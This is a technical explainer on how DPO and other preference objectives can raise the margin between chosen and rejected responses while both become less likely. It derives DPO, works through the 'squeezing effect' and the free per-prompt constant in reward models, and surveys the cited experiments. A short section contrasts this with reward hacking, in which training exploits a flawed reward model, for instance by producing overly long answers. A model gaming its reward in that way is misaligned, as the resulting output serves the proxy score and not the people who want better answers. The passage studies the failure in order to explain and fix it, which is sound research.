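# When relative training objectives are met by making the alternatives worse

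## Objectives that see only a difference

Training a language model to prefer one answer over another can leave the model less likely to give the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed this in about as small a setting as one could build. They took OLMo-1B, a small open language model, and a single prompt asking whether a certain statement is something the model would say. They then trained the model to prefer the one-word answer "No" over the one-word answer "Never". The training loss, which is the number that training brings down, fell at every step in the runs they report. Yet in the course of those runs the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01. (Both numbers are averages over runs with different prompts, and they mark the largest drop between any two points in training, so 0.85 is not necessarily where the model started.)

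The model was being trained to prefer "No" to "Never", but the lost probability went to other words. Five steps into training, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, most of the probability was on a lower-case "no" preceded by a space, which a language model treats as a different word from "No". Razin and colleagues call it *likelihood displacement* when the probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves.

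The optimiser worked as intended, since the loss measured only how far "No" stood above "Never". That gap widened because "Never" fell even faster than "No". Many machine learning objectives likewise score an option only against other options, with no fixed standard for it to meet. Examples include a model that learns to imitate human comparisons and a place on a leaderboard. Such a score improves just as much when the alternatives get worse as when the favoured option gets better, which is a problem when people want the favoured option itself to improve.

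### How a language model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax is a simple example of the problem, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The first token has a probability of 0.67. Raising its logit by 1 increases that probability to 0.84, and so does lowering the other two logits by 1. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

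The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so people work with the logarithm. The *log-probability* of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ under a model $\pi$, written $\log \pi(y\mid x)$, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens and is never above zero. A response of twenty tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −20, or roughly two chances in a billion. Such low probabilities are ordinary because any exact wording competes with an enormous number of others. A difference of one unit in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so a difference of ten units is a factor of about 22,000.

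### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model in stages. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they collect example responses and train the model to make them more likely. The SFT loss on a response is its negative log-probability, so the loss falls only if that response becomes more probable.

Preference training comes next and uses comparisons as data. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of which a human or another model has judged better. The better one is the *chosen* response, $y_c$, and the other is the *rejected* response, $y_r$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Training normally starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model, the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$,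 is the baseline for measuring change.

To learn from comparisons one needs some assumption about how they come about. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards as follows:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

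Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The middle expression is a softmax over two options and, like any softmax, depends only on the differences between its inputs. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the better response a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of −7 and −8.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

The older way to use such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues devised direct preference optimization (DPO) to do this in one stage, without the separate reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that DPO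 came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about that autumn for people to find data and settings that made it work. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted much more research on it. Most of the evidence on likelihood displacement concerns DPO and its relatives, so its derivation matters here.

It begins with the problem that the second stage of RLHF sets:

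$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses, and the second is the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

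This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by taking the reference model and reweighting every response by its exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The *partition function* $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

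Unfortunately nobody can compute it directly. The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are already about $10^{94}$ responses of length twenty. The trick in DPO is to turn the formula round and express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note, $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains contains only log-probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking minus the logarithm of the predicted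 chance of the observed preference gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training minimises the average of this over all pairs. Here $\hat r(y)$ is the *implicit reward* of a response, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is positive if the response has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely.

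The cancellation makes DPO practical, but it also removes information. The quantity $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a kind of average reward over everything the reference model might write, with extra weight on the best responses. The exact solution makes a response more likely than it was under the reference model only if its reward exceeds that average. Comparing $y_c$ with $y_r$ does not show whether either one's reward does. If both are worse than what the reference model would usually write, the exact solution makes both less likely, including the chosen one, and if both are excellent, it makes both more likely. The DPO loss for the pair is the same in either case because it no longer includes $Z(x)$.

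### What a common shift does to the loss

A *relative objective* is a training target or evaluation that depends on an option's score only through its difference from, or ratio to, the scores of others. Those others are the *comparators*. There is an easy test: add the same constant to every score the objective uses, and see whether its value changes. (Where an objective uses ratios, take logarithms first; a ratio of probabilities is a difference of log-probabilities.)

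DPO passes the test, so it is a relative objective. Define the *margin* as the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's:

$$m=\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$$

Let $m$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities changes neither $m$ nor the loss. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published subtracts the rejected log-probability from the chosen one before computing the loss. It also returns the separate implicit rewards, detached from the gradient, so they can be monitored but don't affect training.

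The KL penalty in the original problem was meant to keep the model close to the reference, and it covers every response the model might write. The DPO loss for a given pair depends on the reference model only through the number $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which sets where the margin starts. The reference model therefore doesn't limit how far the two log-probabilities can move together.

Rafailov and colleagues discuss a version of this freedom for rewards. They prove that adding any function of the prompt to a reward function leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, which they describe as a well-known under-specification of such models. They also prove that the optimal model stays the same, so the freedom is harmless for rewards. Shifting log-probabilities, however, changes what the model writes.

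Rafailov and colleagues show that requiring probabilities to sum to one picks out exactly one reward function from each family of equivalent ones. But the requirement applies to all responses taken together, so the log-probabilities of any two can still rise or fall together. Adding 5 to the log-probability of every possible response would violate the requirement, but adding 5 to two of them, or subtracting 10, is possible as long as the remaining responses make up the difference. Comparisons linking every response to every other would fix all the log-probabilities, but a real dataset typically has two responses per prompt.

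The SFT loss, by contrast, is minus the log-probability of the example response, so if that log-probability falls by 10, the loss rises by 10. SFT is therefore not a relative objective in terms of log-probabilities, though it is in terms of logits, because softmax raises the probability of the example response when other logits fall. Whether an objective is relative depends on which scores it is described in, and for preference training the scores that matter most are the log-probabilities of the responses.

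Most methods that learn from pairs share DPO's general form, which *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) describes as a loss function applied to the score of the preferred response minus the score of the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues list DPO, IPO, SLiC, REBEL and GPO as methods that take this form with log-probabilities as the scores. DPO's derivation also extends from pairs to rankings of several responses, and $Z(x)$ cancels there too, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this version is far less common in practice.

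### Three routes to a larger margin

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −20 at the start of training and the rejected one −22. The model is identical to the reference at this point, so $m=m_{\mathrm{ref}}=2$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.693. We can compare three possible outcomes of training using $\beta=0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Probability of the chosen response | DPO loss |
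|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −22 | 2 | as at the start | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −18 | −24 | 6 | about 7 times higher | 0.513 |
| Both fall | −30 | −36 | 6 | about 22,000 times lower | 0.513 |
| Both rise | −10 | −16 | 6 | about 22,000 times higher | 0.513 |

All three end states have a margin of 6, which is 4 more than the reference margin, so the loss in each is $-\log\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.513$. The implicit rewards of the chosen response are +0.2, −1.0 and +1.0, but the rejected response's implicit reward is always 0.4 lower. An SFT loss on the chosen response would differ across the three, with values of 18, 30 and 10.

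The incentive to widen the gap further is also the same in all three end states. The slope of the DPO loss is about −0.04 with respect to the chosen log-probability and about +0.04 with respect to the rejected one. Raising the chosen log-probability by one unit therefore reduces the loss by as much as lowering the rejected one by one unit, whatever their current values.

The incentive to widen the margin never disappears, because the loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. Reducing the loss to 0.05 on this pair would take a margin about 30 units above the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that DPO can keep widening margins when the labels are nearly separable, which roughly means that the model can fit almost all the stated preferences at once. The changes to the model can therefore become large, however training happens to widen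 the margin.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, sort the possibilities in the same way. Both log-probabilities can rise, with the chosen one rising faster; both can fall, with the chosen one falling more slowly; or the chosen one can hold steady or rise while the rejected one falls. They take the last of these as the natural goal for a model that has already been through SFT, though they add that it isn't the best outcome in every case. It is also the outcome that the usual description of DPO suggests. Rafailov and colleagues themselves explain the update intuitively as increasing the likelihood of preferred completions and decreasing that of dispreferred ones.

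The loss requires less than that description suggests. When both responses become more likely, the margin does not show how much the rejected one has gained. In the example, it ends up about 400 times more likely than it was at the start. Both responses can also become less likely, and this happens in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites a long list of studies for DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

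## When lowering the alternatives is a failure and when it is harmless

Preference training is partly meant to make rejected responses less likely, so a loss that improves because the rejected response fell isn't automatically a problem. The worry about relative objectives rests on four premises:

1. The objective depends only on the difference between the favoured option's score and the scores of its comparators.
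2. The optimiser can move the comparators.
3. Lowering the comparators is at least as easy as raising the favoured option.
4. Something people value depends on the favoured option's absolute level.

If all four premises hold, training can improve the objective while what people value gets worse, and nothing in the objective will correct this. But each premise is false in some ordinary situations.

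### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, count equations to explain why DPO's loss does not determine the probabilities of the two responses. They use soft labels, which set the target probability that the chosen response wins below one, say at 10/11, so the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin. With $\beta=1$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, the loss is lowest whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. This is one equation with two unknowns, so probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy it, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 as the last number, but that would make the ratio 5.) The two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, which limits how far they can rise together, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

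Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that starting training at the reference model and using $\beta$ to keep the model close to it gives little protection. They consider data in which no response occurs in more than one pair, and a model with a separate parameter for every response. The ordinary DPO loss then approaches its lowest value whenever the probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and the chosen ones keep some probability, however little. Nearly all of the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a state but does not prevent it. Fisch and colleagues compare this with overfitting, but unlike in ordinary overfitting, the model ends up almost never producing anything like the good responses it trained on.

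A separate parameter for every response is a strong assumption, since real networks use the same parameters for all responses. Fisch and colleagues reply that the assumption is more realistic than it looks, because preference datasets usually have one or a few annotations per pair and models have billions of parameters. Still, their result shows only that the loss permits a collapse, and whether training produces one depends on the other premises.

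### Comparators that cannot move

If the comparator is fixed, any relative improvement is also an absolute one. Suppose a loss compared the chosen response's current log-probability with its log-probability under the frozen reference model. Only the current log-probability can change, so the difference grows only if the chosen response becomes more likely. DPO also uses frozen reference log-probabilities, but it subtracts the rejected response's current log-probability as well, which comes from the network in training and can fall without limit.

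A comparator can also be partly fixed. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and its original value:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

However small $\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$ becomes, the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. This puts a floor under the chosen response too. If the loss never rises above its starting value, the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$ to the mixture never falls below its starting value, which is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$. Multiplying that ratio by the smallest possible mixture gives

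$$\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response's probability can fall by at most half, but the proof covers only a single preference pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee does not cover those pairs.

### Which side is easier to move

Lowering the rejected response's probability can increase the margin more than raising the chosen response's, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero but can fall without limit. Cho and colleagues plot the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 (chosen) and 0.1 (rejected). Raising the chosen response's probability to certainty would add 0.92 to the margin. Halving the rejected response's probability adds 0.69, and each further halving adds the same amount. This matters less for whole responses, since one that starts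 at a log-probability of −20 can rise by 20.

Cho and colleagues also argue that updates become unbounded as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$. This argument seems weaker than it looks. The optimiser changes probabilities only through logits, and the derivative of softmax contributes a factor of the probability, which cancels that growth. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which never exceeds one.

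That formula does give a reason to expect asymmetry, though a conditional one. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and the rejected token 0.01, the loss pulls the chosen token's logit up with a strength of 0.1 and pushes the rejected token's logit down with a strength of 0.99. Swap the two probabilities and the strengths swap as well. So lowering the rejected token is easier when the model already favours the chosen one, which is roughly the situation that SFT on the chosen responses creates. (Shared parameters complicate this further, because an update aimed at one response also moves the other.)

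DPO itself multiplies each pair's whole update by $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the observed preference, so pairs with a wide margin have little influence. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, which covers models that take both images and text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) think this reduction comes too late. When $a$ is between 0.8 and 0.99, the rejected response may already be very unlikely, yet the update still has between a fifth and a hundredth of its maximum weight. The same factor applies to the chosen response, so it makes the update smaller without changing its direction.

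### When the absolute level matters

Some uses of a model depend only on the differences between responses' scores. If someone uses the implicit rewards to pick the better of two drafts, lowering both rewards by the same amount doesn't change the choice. When the model generates text, the absolute level matters too, because a response's probability is how often the model will produce it.

Even then, a fall in the chosen response's probability may be harmless. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the chosen response isn't necessarily better than what the model wrote before preference training. It may be the less bad of two poor answers, perhaps from a weaker model, and raising its probability could make the model worse. The exact solution of the RLHF problem also lowers the chosen response's probability when both answers are worse than the reference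 model's usual output. A falling probability is therefore evidence of harm only if the chosen response is good compared with what the model usually writes.

People care about the total probability of good responses more than about one exact wording, since any particular long response is so improbable that its disappearance would go unnoticed. That total could hold steady if paraphrases gained the probability that the chosen response lost. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked two kinds of paraphrase of the chosen responses, written by ChatGPT, and found that their probability also fell during DPO, faster than that of the chosen responses. These paraphrases are a small sample of all the good answers to a prompt, but the result is evidence against the idea that the probability merely moved to a different wording.

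### Complete and partial comparisons

Whether a relative objective determines absolute levels also depends on how many of the options it compares. For example, if a model has only three options, with logits (2, 1, 0), and training to favour the first changes them to (1.5, −1, −2), the first option's logit falls but its probability rises from 0.665 to 0.899. Softmax ignores a common shift, so the new logits are equivalent to (2, −0.5, −1.5), where the first logit is unchanged and the others have fallen. When softmax covers every option, pushing all the others down is therefore the same as raising the target.

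The lower logit still matters if something other than this softmax uses it, such as a filter that accepts an answer only when its raw logit exceeds a threshold, or a program that compares raw logits across prompts. It also matters if the list of options grows. If a fourth option with a fixed logit of 2 is added to the example, the change in logits that raised the favoured option's probability among three options instead lowers it from 0.399 to 0.362. This happens because training never compared the favoured option with the fourth.

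Each DPO comparison includes only two of the vast number of possible responses. If the combined probability of those two falls, the probability of other responses must rise. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) demonstrates this in a small artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. In one case, the reference model gave a probability of 0.11 to a response that was absent from the preference data, and DPO raised it to 0.23. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, reduced the problem in the same task because of its explicit KL penalty.

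Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, attribute DPO's failure to constrain absolute log-probabilities to missing comparisons between responses. They show that an idealised DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, splits into two parts. One part raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often that response wins. The other is a regulariser that ignores the preference labels and pulls the implicit rewards of each pair towards each other. If the regulariser covers every possible response, it reaches zero only when the model equals the reference, so it constrains absolute levels. Ordinary DPO in effect applies it only to the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, which leaves absolute levels unconstrained.

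With the full regulariser, the best solution (where one exists) multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same factor $C$. The factor is larger than $C$ for responses that win more than half the time and smaller than $C$ for those that lose more than half the time. The new probabilities must sum to one, so the average of the factors, weighted by the reference probabilities, is one. With a single pair, the chosen response has the largest factor, so that factor must be above one, and the response ends up more likely than it was under the reference model.

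Running a regulariser over every possible response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues treat all unlabelled responses as a single group, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. For a preference pair, the three options (chosen, rejected and everything else) then cover every possible response, with almost no extra computation. They prove that the labelled responses get the same probabilities as they would with the full regulariser. However, the method doesn't control how probability moves between responses within the group.

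### The squeezing effect

When training pushes an unlikely option down, the probability that moves does not spread out evenly. It tends to go to whichever option was already the most likely, and much of it comes from options that the update never targeted. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*, and it follows from the softmax formula. Let $y$ be the option that training pushes down. The derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1-p_y$ with respect to the option's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other option $j$. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ therefore changes the logits by

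$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad (j\neq y)$$

Every other logit rises, but in proportion to the option's current probability, so the leader's rises most. To see what this does to the probabilities, one can use a standard approximation for small steps, which *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out:

$$\Delta p_i\approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i-\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

An option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. With the logit changes above, an option $i$ other than $y$ gains only if $p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y$.

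If four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one, the threshold is 0.432, so only the most likely option gains probability. The table gives the exact results of one step with $\eta=1$, along with two other cases for comparison.

| Starting probabilities | Option pushed down | Probabilities after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.14, 0.01 | the last (0.01) | 0.692, 0.203, 0.102, 0.002 |
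| 0.60, 0.25, 0.14, 0.01 | the first (0.60) | 0.450, 0.359, 0.180, 0.011 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | the last (0.25) | 0.297, 0.297, 0.297, 0.109 |

In the top row, the leader gains 0.092, but the targeted option started at only 0.01 and loses 0.008. Over nine tenths of the leader's gain comes from the two options in the middle. If the second option was a good answer, it has fallen from 0.25 to 0.203 although nothing targeted it. In the other two rows, every untargeted option gains. So pushing an option down is harmless to the others when the distribution is flat or when that option is the leader, but it does damage when the model already gave the option almost no probability.

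Ren and Sutherland analyze a simple classifier with fixed input features. When training pushes down one option in this setting, that option always loses probability. The most likely of the other options always gains, because its logit rises at least as much as any other. The remaining options may rise or fall, but more of them tend to fall when the distribution is more peaked and when the option being pushed down is less likely.

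The logarithm in the loss makes the effect worse. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses training that minimises the probability of an error directly instead of its logarithm. The most likely option still benefits most, but every logit change is also multiplied by the error's probability. For the option at 0.01, this makes the step a hundred times smaller, and the push shrinks toward zero as the error becomes rare.

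A more serious qualification is that DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position after the same text, the two updates cancel exactly on every other logit, leaving +1 on the chosen token's logit and −1 on the rejected one's. If the second option in the top row of the table is the chosen one, the probabilities become 0.422, 0.477, 0.098 and 0.003, so the chosen option's probability nearly doubles. Squeezing of this kind therefore cannot explain why "No" became less likely in the experiment with "No" and "Never", where both words answered the same prompt. The explanation there has to involve shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and argue that squeezing dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar. In longer responses, the preceding texts differ once the responses diverge. The squeezing then happens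 along the rejected response and affects the chosen one only to the extent that the network treats the two texts alike.

### Experiments on squeezing

Ren and Sutherland first tested the effect on a classifier with 50 classes and random weights. When every class started at about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution in which only classes 5 to 11 were likely. Pushing down class 11, the most likely one, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, with a probability of roughly one in 100,000, greatly raised class 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes.

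The language-model experiments used Pythia and Qwen1.5, two families of small open models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets (Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback) and tracked the log-probabilities of different types of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected responses kept growing while the log-probabilities of both, and of their paraphrases, fell. In several models, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses rose briefly before falling.

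To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), this sum rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. The rise is good evidence that the model's predictions became much more concentrated, but weaker evidence about what the model would write, because the preceding text always came from the chosen response and the most likely tokens at successive positions may not form a sensible sentence.

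Longer SFT before DPO made probabilities fall more steeply during DPO, as one would expect if SFT sharpens the distribution and leaves the rejected responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland also ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would not be pushing down responses that were already improbable. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly, and the concentration was weaker. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), accordingly attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent" rather than to the lowering of responses as such.

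Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated Ren and Sutherland's classifier experiment, including the flat, peaked and 1,000-class cases, and say they reproduced the original observations. However, Ren and Sutherland saw the top class rise a great deal, while the only figure Mouiche and Bahi report for the push against an unlikely class is a change of about three millionths, and they describe the update as effectively frozen. They don't define this figure where they report it, so the two results are hard to compare. The results could be consistent if the top class in the repetition already held nearly all the probability. If only five millionths were left for the other classes, a unit step would cut each by about 63% and still move only three millionths in total.

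Their language model results are clearer. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH data, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and of rejected ones by 26.4, while the most likely tokens gained 5.9. Unrelated responses fell by 25 or 28 (the paper gives both figures). But on LLaMA-7B, a larger model, chosen responses fell by only 0.06 with the same data, and with UltraFeedback they rose by 1.1. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen1.5-7B lost 6.2 on Anthropic-HH. The extra SFT on rejected responses also helped less than hoped. On Pythia-410M, it made unrelated responses fall less, but chosen ones still lost 12.2. Mouiche and Bahi propose instead to weaken the push on responses that are already unlikely. The experiments support the view that squeezing is a real property of softmax and occurs in some language models, but they don't establish that it causes most of the fall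 in chosen responses.

### The difference from reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means that an optimiser exploits errors in a proxy for what people want. In RLHF the proxy is the reward model, which can be unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, reinforcement learning will produce long answers. This would happen even if each answer had a fixed score and was never compared with others, and the natural fix is a more accurate reward model.

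Relative objectives can fail without any such error, even when every label in a preference dataset is correct. The DPO loss does not penalize a fall in probability that both responses share, so more accurate labels would not help, but a fixed comparator or a complete comparison would. This could also be called reward hacking in a broad sense, with the margin as the proxy, and Guo and colleagues describe a reward-hacking effect without a reward model. But using the term this broadly obscures the fact that the two problems need different solutions.

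The harmful and harmless cases can be hard to tell apart from a model's responses alone. Guo and colleagues use growing response length as their sign of reward hacking, and when they trained Pythia-6.9B with DPO on Anthropic-HH, responses became much longer while the model's win rate fell. But the same thing happened with KTO, which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of contrasting pairs. Average length under KTO rose from 113.6 to 235.6. Longer responses therefore don't show that a relative objective is to blame. A more specific sign is that the chosen responses lose log-probability while the margin grows, which developers can check from numbers that DPO already computes.

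## Reward models trained on comparisons

In RLHF, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the scores of a separate reward model. To build one, developers usually take a language model and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, add a small linear layer that turns the network's final hidden state (its internal representation of the prompt and response) into a single number. The reward model scores the two responses of a preference pair separately, giving $r_c$ for the chosen one and $r_r$ for the rejected one, and training minimises

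$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

The derivatives with respect to the two scores are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\partial r_c}=-\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\partial r_r}=+\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big)$$

Gradient descent pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with equal strength. If the scores are 1 and 0, the loss is 0.313 and its derivative with respect to each score has magnitude 0.27. Either raising the chosen score to 2 or lowering the rejected score to −1 reduces the loss to 0.127. A good answer can therefore get a low score just because it lost to a better one.

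The two pushes cancel in the pair's average score, so the loss doesn't control where that average lies. The average moves anyway, because both scores come from the same weights. In the simplest case, only the final linear layer trains. If $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the two responses, a step of size $\eta$ changes the sum of their scores by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big)\big(\lVert h_c\rVert^2-\lVert h_r\rVert^2\big)$$

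The average rises if the chosen response has the longer hidden-state vector and falls if it has the shorter one, regardless of whether the two responses are good or bad.

### A free constant for every prompt

Suppose prompt A has two good answers, which a careful rater would give 8 and 7 out of 10, and prompt B has two bad ones, worth 2 and 1. The three reward models below fit both comparisons equally well.

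| | A, better answer | A, worse answer | B, better answer | B, worse answer | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal to the ratings | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Both pairs centred on zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 |
| Prompt B shifted up by 100 | 8 | 7 | 102 | 101 | 0.313 |

All three rows give the better answer to each prompt a 73% chance of winning. But in the second row, the better of the two bad answers (0.5) scores above the worse of the two good ones (−0.5), and in the third, both bad answers score far above both good ones.

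The same goes for adding any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that this also leaves the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The usual benchmarks for reward models compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't detect the difference between the three rows either.

### Where the constant cancels and where it matters

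Rafailov and colleagues proved that the constant is harmless in the main use of reward models, training under a KL penalty. In the exact solution, it multiplies every response's weight and the partition function by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so it cancels. It also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) combines GRPO with preference reward models.

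Problems arise when a decision depends on comparing scores across prompts or on a meaningful zero. Filtering training data is a common example. A developer who keeps every response scoring above 5 would keep the two good answers under the first reward model in the table, none under the second, and all four under the third.

Combining several reward models can also go wrong, even within one prompt. Cautious developers often prefer the minimum or median score, so that one model's error can't raise the combined score much. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum and median are meaningless if the models have different constants. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 3. The minimums are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores, which its training loss allows,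 changes the minimums to 2 and 1, so the first response wins. Averaging the models avoids this problem, because their constants then shift every response's score by the same amount.

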